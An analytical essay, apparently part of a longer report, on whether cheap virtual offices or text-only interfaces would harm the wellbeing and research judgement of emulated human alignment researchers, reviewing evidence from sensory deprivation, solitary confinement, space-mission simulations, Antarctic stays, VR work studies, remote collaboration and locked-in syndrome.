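The interface would cost a lot compared with the computing it would support. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at its full theoretical speed. Each researcher's body and surroundings would need half of one, or $8,760 a year at normal speed. A brain would cost $17.5 million a year at 10^18 FLOPS and $17,520 at 10^15. Real programs would run well below full speed, so these figures are all too low, but they can still be compared. For a project with 1,000 researchers, the interface would cost as much as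 34 years of computing for their bodies and surroundings.

Giving researchers text-only experience, with no body or world, would save at most $8,760 a year per researcher, whatever the brain cost. But learning how to put text directly into a brain could easily cost another $300 million. With 1,000 researchers, the savings would take 34 years to cover that at normal speed and under two weeks at a thousand times normal speed. Those faster researchers would cost $17.5 trillion a year to run with brains at 10^18, but only $17.5 billion with brains at 10^15, and removing the body and world would then save another $8.8 billion. The saving is therefore mainly worth having when brains are cheap and an operator runs a great many of them or runs them very fast.

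## What long stays in poor surroundings do to people

Simplifying an emulated researcher's body and surroundings is worthwhile only if the researcher can still think well. No emulations exist yet, so the closest evidence comes from living people who have spent hours, months or years in dull or closed places. Leach (2016), in *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, places isolation, solitary confinement and sensory deprivation on one spectrum of decreasing physical and social stimulation. By inference, a bare virtual office shared with colleagues would be near the richer end and text-only experience near the poorer end.

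### Days with nothing to look at

The best-known experiments on sensory monotony began at McGill University in Montreal in 1951. *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954) reports on 22 male students who lay on a bed day and night, getting up only to eat and use the toilet. According to TIME's *Twilight of the Brain*, the laboratory paid students $20 a day to lie in a soundproofed, air-conditioned cubicle. Translucent goggles let in plenty of light but showed them only a foggy glow without any pattern, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves dulled their sense of touch.

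The students could leave whenever they liked, and few stayed longer than two or three days. They slept a good deal at first, then grew restless. Some had planned to review their studies or work through a problem, but found they couldn't concentrate. Many also had visual hallucinations, which usually began as dots or simple patterns and sometimes developed into whole scenes.

An operator would want that kind of sustained thinking from a researcher who experiences only text. Unlike such a researcher, the students had nothing to read or write and nobody to answer them. Text would give an emulation something new and patterned to attend to, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

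Experiments elsewhere found similar effects. Samson (1966) summarises them in a thesis, listing poorer scores on intelligence tests, abnormal perception and hallucinations after a few days, and notes that some volunteers found the conditions intolerable within hours. Leach adds that people who went without normal sight, sound and touch for up to a week became more suggestible. Suggestibility had interested the funders, who feared that Communist interrogators were using isolation to change prisoners' beliefs. If the effect carries over to emulations, an emulated researcher in such conditions might come to agree with whoever was sending the text. That should concern anyone who wants the researcher's independent judgement about what goals an AI should have.

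### How much came from expectation

Part of the effect came from what volunteers expected to feel. In 1964 the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe had 20 students each spend four hours in the same well-lit room, with food, water and some sums to do if they wanted. For ten of them, the experimenters first took a medical history, displayed a tray of emergency drugs and pointed out a panic button. They told the other ten students they were only the comparison group. The first ten showed more of the symptoms that earlier volunteers had reported, although they had undergone almost no sensory deprivation.

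Expectation explains the first McGill results less well, because the hallucinations were not yet famous when those students took part, and the results surprised the experimenters too. An emulated researcher probably would have some expectations, perhaps from novels in which uploaded people go mad. The way an operator introduced the room might therefore affect how the researcher felt in it, and introducing it calmly would take no computing.

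*Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared how 36 people, half of them unusually prone to hallucinations, responded to normal conditions, a "secluded office" and a setting without light or sound. Distorted perception and loss of pleasure increased slightly in the office and more in the dark, silent setting. The sessions were short, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to the office or get worse.

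### Why an hour in a flotation tank is calming

Some people pay to shut out most sensory input in a flotation tank, where they lie in warm, very salty water, usually in darkness and silence, and feel almost no weight or touch. *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018) reports on a one-hour float by 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders, 46 of whom also had depression. They came out less anxious and in a better mood. All of them knew what treatment they were getting, so expectation may have helped here too.

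Repeated floats also seem tolerable. In *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016) randomly assigned 50 people with generalised anxiety to twelve sessions or a waiting list, and the people who floated improved more. *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* reports a trial in which 75 anxious and depressed people were randomly assigned to weekly floats, floats on a schedule they chose, or sessions in a reclining chair. The weekly float group completed 85% of their six sessions, and the group that chose their own schedule completed 89%.

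A flotation tank removes at least as much sensation as the McGill cubicle did, so the loss of sensation can't by itself explain the students' distress. But a weekly one-hour float takes up only 0.6% of the week, and the person goes home afterwards. In *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026) conclude that the outcome depends heavily on how long deprivation lasts and whether the person chose it. People who see it as a threat do worse than people who see it as temporary or necessary, but prolonged isolation harms even those who have prepared for it.

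An emulation with text-only experience would be more like someone who never left the sensory deprivation tank. Consent before the scan would help only up to a point, because the person would be agreeing to something nobody has experienced.

### Prisoners alone in their cells

Prisoners in solitary confinement stay much longer than the McGill students did, but they can still see, hear and touch. The most disputed study of them took place in Colorado between 2007 and 2010. Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement* describes men who spent 23 hours a day in their cells with almost no social contact, got their food through door slots, and exercised and showered alone.

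*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) followed 247 men for a year, testing them about every three months. Some were in solitary, some in ordinary prison and some in a prison for psychiatric care. All the groups improved somewhat between the first and second tests and then stayed fairly stable, though the researchers had expected the men in solitary to get worse. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2012), the mental health of most participants did not decline.

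O'Keefe later wrote for the National Institute of Justice, which had funded the study, that the team had hoped to create common ground but seemed to have divided the two sides further. A Human Rights Watch lawyer on the study's advisory board was surprised by the finding but called it serious research. *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a critical commentary, raises several problems, including how the researchers collected the men's own reports, how they treated crises, and whether men in different groups lived under different conditions.

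The commentary also raises the possibility that solitary confinement had harmed the men before the study began. If it had, the first test would have recorded that damage as their normal state. From the start, many reported more symptoms than ordinary adults. This problem would be easier to avoid with an emulation, because the operator could test the person before the scan and again on the first day in the virtual office.

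The National Institute of Justice notes that prison officials chose who went into solitary, so the groups may not be comparable. The study also didn't measure everything that matters. Earlier research found that men released straight from solitary reoffended much more often than men who first went back to ordinary prison. An emulated researcher might seem well while alone in a virtual office and have trouble only after rejoining other people.

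Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, pooled studies of solitary confinement and linked it to more psychological symptoms and higher mortality. But prisons may send people to solitary because they are already unwell. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, examined both that possibility and the effects of confinement, and describe the existing studies of both as mixed.

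The Colorado result is good evidence that a year of near-total isolation doesn't inevitably cause a steady decline that questionnaires can detect, but given the doubts about the first test, it does little to show that isolation is harmless. Prisoners also live with threats, punishment and very little power over their lives. A dull office with a friendly operator would lack most of that, so prison studies may overstate the harm such an office would do. But if the operator could copy, reset or end the researcher at will, the researcher might feel even more powerless than a prisoner.

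### Crews sealed in together

Volunteers in simulated space missions resemble a team in a virtual office more closely, because they have company, useful work and the right to leave. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) studied the longest such mission, Mars-500, in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. Six healthy men who had trained together lived in a sealed habitat in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. They filled in weekly questionnaires and wore wrist devices that recorded movement and light.

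Nobody left, and the crew's average depression score for the mission was 2.2 out of 100. But only two of the six had neither disturbed sleep nor psychological distress. Of the other four, one reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and in eight of the 74 weeks they were mild or moderate. Another slept worse and worse and made 64% of the crew's missed responses on a test of attention. A third broke up his sleep with daytime naps. The fourth drifted onto a day of nearly 25 hours, so his bedtime moved all the way around the clock about every 25 days.

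These differences mostly appeared early and lasted, so Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter stay might reveal who is vulnerable. Before scanning candidates, an operator could ask them to spend a few weeks in a physical copy of the planned office. That would show how they cope with the dullness and the company, but not with the simulated body.

The questionnaires may have missed some of the distress. Three of the men reported no symptoms of depression in 74 weeks. The man who reported the most symptoms had scored lowest on a pre-mission test of how favorably people present themselves. The others may have felt well, or they may have kept quiet. An emulated researcher who thought complaining would lead to a reset would have a stronger reason to keep quiet than any of these men did.

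Boredom seems to have been a problem. The men rated their workload at 43 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission and between 30 and 33 afterwards, and they slept more and moved less as time went on. They reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other. Two of the men made 85% of these reports. If emulated teams behaved the same way, an operator should expect the researchers to quarrel more with people outside the office than with each other.

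Shorter missions have been easier on their crews. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that researchers found no change in stress levels or sleep patterns during the 105-day pilot for Mars-500. *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) combines data on 121 people in 40 teams, including astronauts who spent 150 to 350 days in space and volunteers who spent 45 to 240 days in habitats on Earth. None had clinically elevated depression. Positive feelings declined over time, while stress and negative feelings depended more on particular events than on how long people had been inside.

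In each of the two missions NASA has completed under its CHAPEA programme, four people spent 378 days in a 160-square-metre habitat inside a hangar in Houston. Kelly Haston, who commanded the first crew, told AFP in *One year on 'Mars'* (2024) that she could have managed another year of every restriction except being away from the people she loved. She felt worst when friends or relatives were going through a hard time and she couldn't respond at once. She had bored and "crabby" days, and passed some of the time by embroidering. She was surprised that her longing to be outdoors grew strong only towards the end. *Back on 'Earth'* (Rice, 2024) reports that her crew ate together throughout and that all four stayed to the end.

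The second crew left NASA's simulated Mars habitat on October 31, 2026, after 378 days without windows, outside sounds or real-time calls (Loggins 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). Messages took up to 22 minutes each way, and for two weeks none got through (Hale 2026, *NASA Sealed 4 People Inside A Windowless Mars Simulation For 378 Days*). The commander, Ross Elder, said that adding a thumbs-up to an email could delay it by another four minutes (Kluger 2026, *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*). The crew grew plants, steered drones and rovers from indoors, and formed a band. NASA has not yet published measurements of their mental health, so the evidence so far is that four carefully chosen people finished the mission and spoke fairly well of it.

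These crews are the best comparison for text-only contact, and their experience suggests that well-chosen people can manage about a year of it. Because the agencies screened their volunteers carefully, that experience is a much weaker guide to a project that has to take whichever specialist agrees to the scan.

### A winter in Antarctica

People can seem well while their brains change. In 2019, Alexander Stahn and colleagues published *Brain changes in response to long-duration Antarctic expeditions*, a study of five men and four women who spent 14 months at Neumayer III, a German research station. For nine of those months, according to the Alfred Wegener Institute's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain*, they were cut off from the outside world, with little privacy and no way to leave. In winter it was almost completely dark, and temperatures fell as low as −50°C.

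Stahn and Kühn (2021) summarise the results in *Brains in space*. The team scanned the expedition members before the expedition and six weeks after it ended, and compared them with people of the same sex and similar age and education who had stayed at home. The dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, had shrunk by about 7% (standard error three percentage points). Parts of the prefrontal cortex had also lost grey matter. Blood levels of BDNF, a protein that helps the brain learn and adapt, had already fallen after the first quarter of the expedition. They were 45% below their starting level on average and had not recovered by the second scan.

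People whose dentate gyrus shrank more did worse on tests of spatial thinking and of choosing between conflicting responses. Their scores on some other tests, including one of matching digits to symbols, did not fall. With only nine people, one unusual person can change these correlations a lot, and Stahn himself advises caution.

*Scientists' brains shrank a bit after an extended stay in Antarctica*, in Science News, lists isolation and the unchanging white landscape as the suspected causes of the shrinkage. Poor sleep, darkness and lack of exercise could also have contributed. Marazziti and colleagues describe a study at another Antarctic station, Concordia, where people also lost grey matter and had partly recovered it five months after leaving. Those who slept well lost less. Concordia is more than 3,200 metres up, so thin air may explain some of the loss there, but it would not explain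 the loss at Neumayer III, which is on an ice shelf near sea level.

Researchers have also found brain changes after stays in other closed environments. After the Mars-500 isolation experiment, scans showed altered wiring near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, which *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* attributes to cramped and unstimulating surroundings. Batool, Jaswal and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal Volumetric Changes in Astronauts*, found that the left hippocampus had shrunk in 17 astronauts after six months in orbit. Weightlessness and radiation could explain the shrinkage, so it is only weak evidence that monotony harms the brain.

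These changes may not carry over directly to an emulation. The dentate gyrus is one of the few places where adult brains may grow new neurons, and in animals isolation slows that growth. If the brain model didn't include new neurons, a dull office couldn't reduce their number, but the emulation would lack them from its first day, and nobody knows how much that would affect its thinking. BDNF might have an effect only if programmers had included it. But if the emulation's synapses changed with experience, they would presumably still adapt to an unchanging room.

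### How soon effects appear

An operator planning short runs needs to know when problems begin. The table below lists the earliest effects that researchers reported, but problems may have begun sooner.

| Conditions | People and length of stay | First reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Bed, goggles and gauntlets (Bexton and colleagues) | 22 students, mostly two or three days | Poor concentration and hallucinations during the stay; in similar studies, some people found it intolerable within hours |
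| Secluded office, then darkness and silence (Daniel and colleagues) | 36 people, short sessions | Slight distortions in the office, stronger ones in the dark, within a session |
| Flotation tank (Feinstein and colleagues) | 50 patients, one hour | Less anxiety and better mood after the hour |
| No company (in Marazziti and colleagues) | 40 adults, ten hours | Brain response to social images like that of hungry people to food |
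| Solitary confinement (O’Keefe and colleagues) | 247 prisoners, including comparison groups, one year | No average decline; slight improvement by about three months |
| Mars-500 pilot | Six people, 105 days | No change in stress or sleep |
| Mars-500 (Basner and colleagues) | Six men, 520 days | Altered sleep timing in the first few months |
| First CHAPEA mission | Four people, 378 days | Boredom at times; strong longing to be outside only near the end |
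| Antarctic station (Stahn and Kühn) | Nine people, 14 months | Less BDNF after about three and a half months; smaller dentate gyrus at the scan after return |

People who lost patterned sight and touch developed problems within hours or days, whereas people in dull but ordinary rooms with company usually took months to develop them. If emulations responded similarly, keeping runs short would do much more to prevent harm from a dull office than from text-only experience. The delay would depend on subjective time, so running the emulation faster would make problems appear sooner in clock time.

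The estimates in months are less certain than those in hours. The Antarctic team scanned brains only before and after the expedition, so the shrinkage could have started in the first weeks. In Mars-500, the slow changes varied so much from one man to another that a sample of six is too small to establish a typical time.

### What all these people still had

Everyone in these studies had a living body. Even the McGill students could stretch, feel their own breathing and get up for meals. The Mars and Antarctic crews walked about, exercised and ate together. Emulated researchers living through text alone would have none of this, so even the harshest of these experiments may understate the effects on them.

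Stahn and Kühn give some reasons to think the body's signals matter. More than a month of bed rest harms several kinds of thinking, including the formation of memories. Damage to the nerves that carry balance signals from the inner ear has been linked to shrinkage of the hippocampus and lasting trouble with spatial memory. A researcher who never left a virtual desk would get few of these signals, and one with text-only experience would get none. Comparing such researchers to people with nerve damage is an inference, and injuries can have effects that missing signals would not.

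People became bored or unhappy in a prison cell, in a Moscow habitat and on an Antarctic plain, even though these were real places with perfect lighting, textures and physics. A photorealistic office would therefore not protect a researcher from monotony. None of the studies shows what a year of crude graphics and a numb body would add, because no volunteer has lived that way.

### What a bare office removes and what it can keep

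These studies differ in how varied the surroundings were, whether people had company, whether they could leave, whether they had a purpose, and how long they stayed. An operator controls all five, and most have little to do with the cost of graphics.

A bare virtual office removes most of the variety. Restoring books, music, and the recorded birdsong and waves that Marazziti and colleagues recommend for people in extreme environments would take almost no computing. The crews also made their own variety through embroidery and a band, which need hands, a few objects and other people. A modest simulation could provide all of these. Fresh tomatoes, which grew in the first CHAPEA habitat, are harder to simulate because they have to taste and smell right. A window whose view changes with the weather and seasons might do more good than showing the same walls in finer detail. The light could also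 follow a 24-hour cycle, which might have helped the man in Moscow whose sleep drifted round the clock.

Providing company takes no extra computing if the colleagues are emulations who would be working anyway, but they have to run at the same speed and keep similar hours. The two men with unusual sleep patterns in Mars-500 were asleep while the others were awake, or the reverse, for a fifth of the mission, and their crewmates rarely named them as people they talked to. An operator who staggered shifts to keep hardware busy could isolate researchers without meaning to. Haston's experience also suggests that good colleagues don't replace a family, which a virtual office can't supply unless the relatives agree to be scanned too.

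The freedom to leave is harder to provide. The Mars-500 crew could have gone home at any time, and in an earlier Moscow study one man walked out on day 63, probably after a conflict at a New Year's party. An emulation whose original body is gone has no such home, but the operator could still let it stop work, move to other surroundings or pause. A pause frees the processors for other uses, so the operator mainly loses the emulation's work. The exit should look ordinary, because one presented as an emergency measure, like Orne and Scheibe's panic button, may frighten the people it is supposed to reassure.

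A sense of purpose takes no computing, and emulated researchers would have more of it than most prisoners. Their work may still become monotonous. The Mars-500 crew took part in 91 experiments and had a simulated Mars landing midway through their mission, yet their workload seemed lighter after the first few months. A researcher stuck on one proof for a year would have no such milestone to look forward to. Smaller problems with clear endings might help, as might hearing that someone outside had used the results.

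Duration is the easiest of these to misjudge, because the operator and the researcher experience time at different speeds. At a thousand times normal speed, 20 minutes without outside contact would last two weeks for the researcher, as long as the communications blackout in the second CHAPEA mission. If the operator left the emulation running from eleven at night, it would experience the equivalent of the entire 378-day mission by shortly after eight the next morning.

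## How narrow interfaces affect research work

An emulated researcher could stay in good spirits in a plain virtual office and still do worse work there. A small saving in computing would then not justify the worse work. Several studies have compared living people's work in virtual-reality headsets, over video calls and through text with work at ordinary desks and in shared rooms, but applying their results to emulations is an inference.

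### A week of office work in a headset

*Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test so far of a full-time virtual office. Sixteen university employees and researchers did their usual work eight hours a day, five days a week, for two weeks. They spent one week using a virtual screen in an Oculus Quest 2 headset and the other using a physical screen that filled about the same part of their view, with the same low resolution and the same keyboard and touchpad. Half of them started with the headset. Two more people quit on their first day in the headset, one with a migraine after four hours and the other with anxiety, nausea and disorientation after about two.

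The table gives averages for those who finished. The last column gives partial eta squared, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the change of setting, after excluding lasting differences between people.

| Measure | Desk | Headset | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing speed (words a minute) | 46.9 | 43.1 | −8% | 0.36 |
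| Own rating of productivity (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.11 | −16% | 0.46 |
| Absorption in the work, or "flow" | 4.76 | 4.11 | −14% | 0.39 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 34.4 | 46.5 | +35% | 0.46 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 3.49 | +42% | 0.44 |
| Wellbeing (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 4.25 | −20% | 0.49 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 73.9 | 54.7 | −26% | 0.58 |
| Simulator sickness | 9.2 | 34.3 | 3.7 times | 0.62 |

The changes in the table are calculated from the paper's averages. Its summary reports a 36% fall in usability, which those averages don't support.

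Typing speed is the only direct measure of output here, and it fell the least. The 16% fall in productivity is in how productive people felt, on a scale that starts at 1, so it doesn't mean they got 16% less done. They took about the same number of breaks in both weeks, but the average break lasted ten minutes with the headset and seven without it.

Much of the trouble came from the hardware. Eleven of the 16 complained about comfort, especially the headset's weight and its pressure on the face. One described "45 minutes of high performance and then 3 hours of headache". An emulation would not wear a physical headset, so it would avoid the weight and the optical blur.

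People often feel sick in a headset because they see movement that their inner ears don't register. A good body simulation would calculate an emulation's view and sense of balance from the same head movement, so the two would agree. If the operator left out balance, or the view lagged behind the head, the emulation might feel as sick as the volunteers did, and it couldn't get relief by removing a headset.

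Other complaints were about the setting. Three people found it a bit scary that they couldn't see whether anyone else was in the room, and two missed having paper to write on. A badly furnished virtual office could cause the same problems. But nine people liked the isolation because it helped them concentrate, and three preferred the headset week overall.

Biener and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the hardware from those of the setting. Doing so would have taken something like a third week, in which people carried the headset's weight while working at the real desk. If the hardware caused the whole loss, a virtual office of this quality might not reduce an emulation's output at all. But the volunteers went home every evening and spent only 40 of the week's 168 hours in the headset, so the study could also understate the effect of living in a virtual office.

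### Longer use and newer headsets

People adapt to the headset, at least partly. Eye strain fell faster during the headset week than during the desk week. *Hold Tight* (2024) examines video from the first, third and last days of the same experiment and concludes that people adjusted to the headset, but not enough for it to match the desk.

There is very little evidence from longer periods. *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (Biener, Winston and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who had used Apple's Vision Pro headset regularly for at least six months. The participants said they had got used to it and that it could make them more productive. However, they were enthusiasts who had bought an expensive device and kept using it, and nobody measured their output. The interviews mainly show that some people take to this kind of work, which is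 useful to an operator who can choose whom to scan.

*Apple Vision Pro* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Koshelev and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 papers on the headset, many of them small pilot studies. In one study, people looked for diverticulitis, a bowel disease, on CT scans. They took a median of 57 seconds per case in the headset and 31 seconds at a desktop computer, but were equally accurate. In another, people remembered less of text-heavy lessons when they studied them in the headset. In a third, people working alone got better at ignoring distractions as their surroundings became more immersive.

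An operator could deal with the slower scan reading more easily than the poorer memory. It is easy to measure that a task takes 84% longer, and more copies or faster hardware can make up the time. But a researcher who reads at the usual speed and remembers less of a long paper would look just as productive as before. The headset's blur may explain the poorer memory, in which case an emulation would not have the problem.

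### Fewer ideas over video

A fixed virtual room in which colleagues appear only on a screen is much like a permanent video call. Andrews (2022), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, describes two experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav that compared video calls with meetings in person. In the laboratory, 602 people worked in pairs and thought of new uses for frisbees and bubble wrap. Pairs in the same room came up with 15% to 20% more ideas than pairs on video. In the second experiment, 1,490 engineers at a multinational company worked on ideas for new products. Again, the pairs who met in person had about 15% more ideas, and their ideas differed more from one another.

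The video pairs picked the best ideas as well as the in-person pairs did, and possibly better. Scientific American reports that the engineers' final ideas were equally good in both groups. The way people spoke to each other also suggested equal trust and social connection.

Brucks and Levav think people have fewer ideas over video because they keep their eyes on the screen. They furnished the lab rooms with ordinary office equipment and a few odd objects, including a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton. People who met in person looked around more and remembered more of these objects, and those who remembered more tended to have more ideas. This is a correlation, and people in a livelier conversation might notice more, but the explanation is plausible.

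If the explanation is right, emulated colleagues should share a room with things worth looking at. That conflicts with the earlier suggestion that a plain room may be better during working hours. Both could be true, since a plain room might help a researcher finish a known task but make it harder to think of a new one. The evidence on scenery is mixed. Biener and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred to work in virtual nature but got more done in a virtual office, and another in which a virtual forest improved thinking.

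Meetings in virtual reality are closer to what an emulated team would have. In *Virtual reality, face-to-face, and 2D video conferencing differently impact fatigue, creativity, flow*, Macchi and De Pisapia (2024) asked employees of an Italian electricity company to spend 20 minutes thinking of ideas and 20 minutes ranking them. Groups averaged 16.8 ideas in virtual reality, 16.2 in person and 15.6 by video. These differences are far too small to support the summary's claim that meeting in person was best for ideas.

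These results are also too uncertain to show that the settings are equal. The reported statistics imply a margin of error large enough to hide a 15% difference between video and meeting in person. The results are clearer on how absorbed people felt. They scored 5.12 in person, 5.05 in virtual reality and 4.55 on video, so virtual reality avoided most of the drop seen on video. Meetings in virtual reality were more tiring, partly because the headset strained people's eyes.

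A shared virtual room doesn't always make people feel that they are together. *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, published in January 2026, found that this feeling was strongest in person, weaker in virtual reality, and weakest over video, but the difference between virtual reality and video was not statistically significant. According to the paper, earlier work found a clearer advantage for virtual reality.

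### Breakthroughs and distance

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) studied research itself, rather than a task like thinking of uses for a frisbee. They used about 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patent applications, and they counted a team as remote if its members worked in different cities.

Their measure of a breakthrough depends on how later papers cite a paper. It counts as a development of the older work it built on if later papers cite both, and as disruptive if they cite it without the older work, because it then seems to have replaced that work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

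The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of that gap reflects differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, experience and other factors, and compared each author's papers with that author's other papers, the share fell from 20.4% to 19.5%. The adjusted share of disruptive patents fell from 58.2% to 56.5%. Papers by distant teams also received more citations, so they would have looked better if judged by citations alone.

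Scientists did different parts of the work when their team was remote. Lin and colleagues matched authors to nearly 90,000 published statements of who contributed what. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%. The chance that they helped with the writing fell from 60% to 49%, and with data analysis from 58% to 50%, while the chance that they carried out experiments rose slightly, from 42% to 43%. Two members of a remote team were also less likely to work on the idea together, especially if one was much better known than the other.

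A team split between two cities is only roughly comparable to a team working through a narrow interface. Its members might have exchanged letters in 1965 or used video in 2019, but they could also visit each other, and they had full lives where they lived. The study therefore shows that being together helps people form ideas, but it can't show which part of being together matters. Emulated colleagues in one virtual building would count as a local team, however far apart their computers were. If the operator ran each of them alone and let them exchange only messages, they would be more like a remote team.

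### Working through text

Text has one advantage over talking because everyone can type at once. In a spoken discussion only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas or give up on them while they wait. *Getting with the times*, a 2018 review of research on group decisions, says that groups using chat, instant messages or email produce more ideas because their members don't have to wait.

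The same review reports that virtual teams do worse than teams that meet in person, both in general and at making decisions. One possible cause is that members of virtual teams treat information that challenges their initial view much as they treat irrelevant information. These findings cover several kinds of virtual teams, so they don't isolate the effect of text.

Macchi and De Pisapia cite an older experiment that compared text with voice, video and meeting in person, and found no significant difference in the quality or creativity of groups' ideas. The evidence therefore gives some reason to worry about decisions made through text, but doesn't show that text makes ideas worse. Nobody seems to have tested groups who worked only through text for months on a hard problem. The relay experiment described earlier, in which programmers passed on notes to strangers, came closest to research,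 but each person had only ten minutes.

Typing also takes longer than speaking. People in conversation speak at about 150 words a minute, while Biener and colleagues' volunteers typed about 47 at a desk. An hour's discussion contains about 9,000 words and would take one person more than three hours to type. People write more concisely than they talk, so they would lose less time than this, but they may leave out half-formed doubts they would have mentioned aloud.

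If emulated researchers could communicate with people outside only through text, they could still talk normally among themselves. But the people outside, who have to decide whether to trust the work, would not hear a researcher hesitate before answering or see colleagues exchange glances. Their objections would also arrive as text, and if emulated teams behaved like the virtual teams in the review, they might give those objections too little weight.

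### People who can think but hardly move

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows damage to the brainstem, leaves people conscious and able to think, but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. In the classic form they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Because they can still see and hear their surroundings, their situation is like that of an emulation that perceives a full world but whose only output is slow text, not one that experiences only text.

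In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period of their life before the illness. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) rated their lives at zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

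Of the 168 people invited, 91 (54%) replied, and 26 of those replies lacked essential answers, which left 65. The share of the 168 who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the group look happier than it was. Helpers filled in the forms, so some patients may have been reluctant to complain. Many of the 65 were also no longer fully locked in, because 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs.

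People were more likely to be unhappy if they had recovered no speech, had anxiety, or had been locked in for a shorter time. The link with time suggests that people adapt, and Bruno and colleagues say that wellbeing may take up to a year to settle. But the link could also arise because unhappy patients die sooner. The happiness people reported also had limits, since 58% of those who answered didn't want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped.

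Later work mostly agrees that many locked-in people live better than outsiders expect. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of them reported a stable or better quality of life at the end, and how disabled they were at the start didn't predict how they felt later. The 39 included only patients who had survived and were willing to answer twice. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed the wider literature and also found that patients rate their lives more highly than carers and relatives assume.

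These studies suggest that a narrow output need not make an emulated researcher miserable if it can still perceive a rich world and has time to adjust. They offer much less evidence about work. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye, so sustained thought is possible with locked-in syndrome. But only 21% of the people in Bruno and colleagues' survey spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Illness and dependence on carers probably explain much of that, and an emulation would have neither a damaged brainstem nor a body that needs nursing.

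A narrow output can also hide suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients had pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking, and most of them said they didn't tell clinical staff about it. An operator could spare an emulated researcher this pain, but if every message takes effort, it may report results and leave out that something feels wrong, so the operator would have to ask regularly.

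### Output and judgement in alignment research

Most of these studies count outputs, such as words typed, ideas listed or papers that others later cite in a certain way. Some alignment research is also easy to count, but much of its value lies in judgement, such as choosing which problem to work on or sensing that a persuasive argument has a gap. None of the studies tested alignment researchers, so applying the results to them is an inference.

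Well-defined tasks held up best. People read scans as accurately in a headset as at a desk, and pairs on video chose well among ideas they already had. But people were worse at thinking of new ideas over video, and distant collaborators shared less of the work of conceiving research. Alignment researchers still disagree about the central problems, so they probably do more of this open-ended work than people in a settled science. The adjusted loss in disruptive papers was small, but even a small loss could matter in a field that needs a few very good ideas.

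A loss of judgement could also be much harder to see than a loss of ideas. Suppose a researcher reviews 200 safety arguments a year, 20 of which contain a fatal flaw. In a good office she finds 18 of the flaws, and in a poor one she finds 17. She reviews the same number of arguments in both, and her reports read equally well, but in the poor office she approves three flawed arguments instead of two, a 50% increase.

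An operator would need a large test to detect this. By the usual statistical standards, a test with a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% needs about 680 flawed arguments for each office. With emulations, copies of the researcher from one saved state could review the same arguments in both offices without remembering them, which might halve the number needed. Each copy could also stop before it got tired. But a copy that had just arrived would reveal little about a researcher who had lived in the office for a year, so the operator would have to let one settle in first.

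Experts writing such a test would also have to know where the flaws were. They can know this for mathematics or computer code, but not for a question such as what goals a powerful AI should have, because nobody has the answers. The operator would have to hope that a researcher who still finds flaws in proofs also still has sound judgement about values, but an isolated researcher could remain good at mathematics while gradually caring less about people outside.

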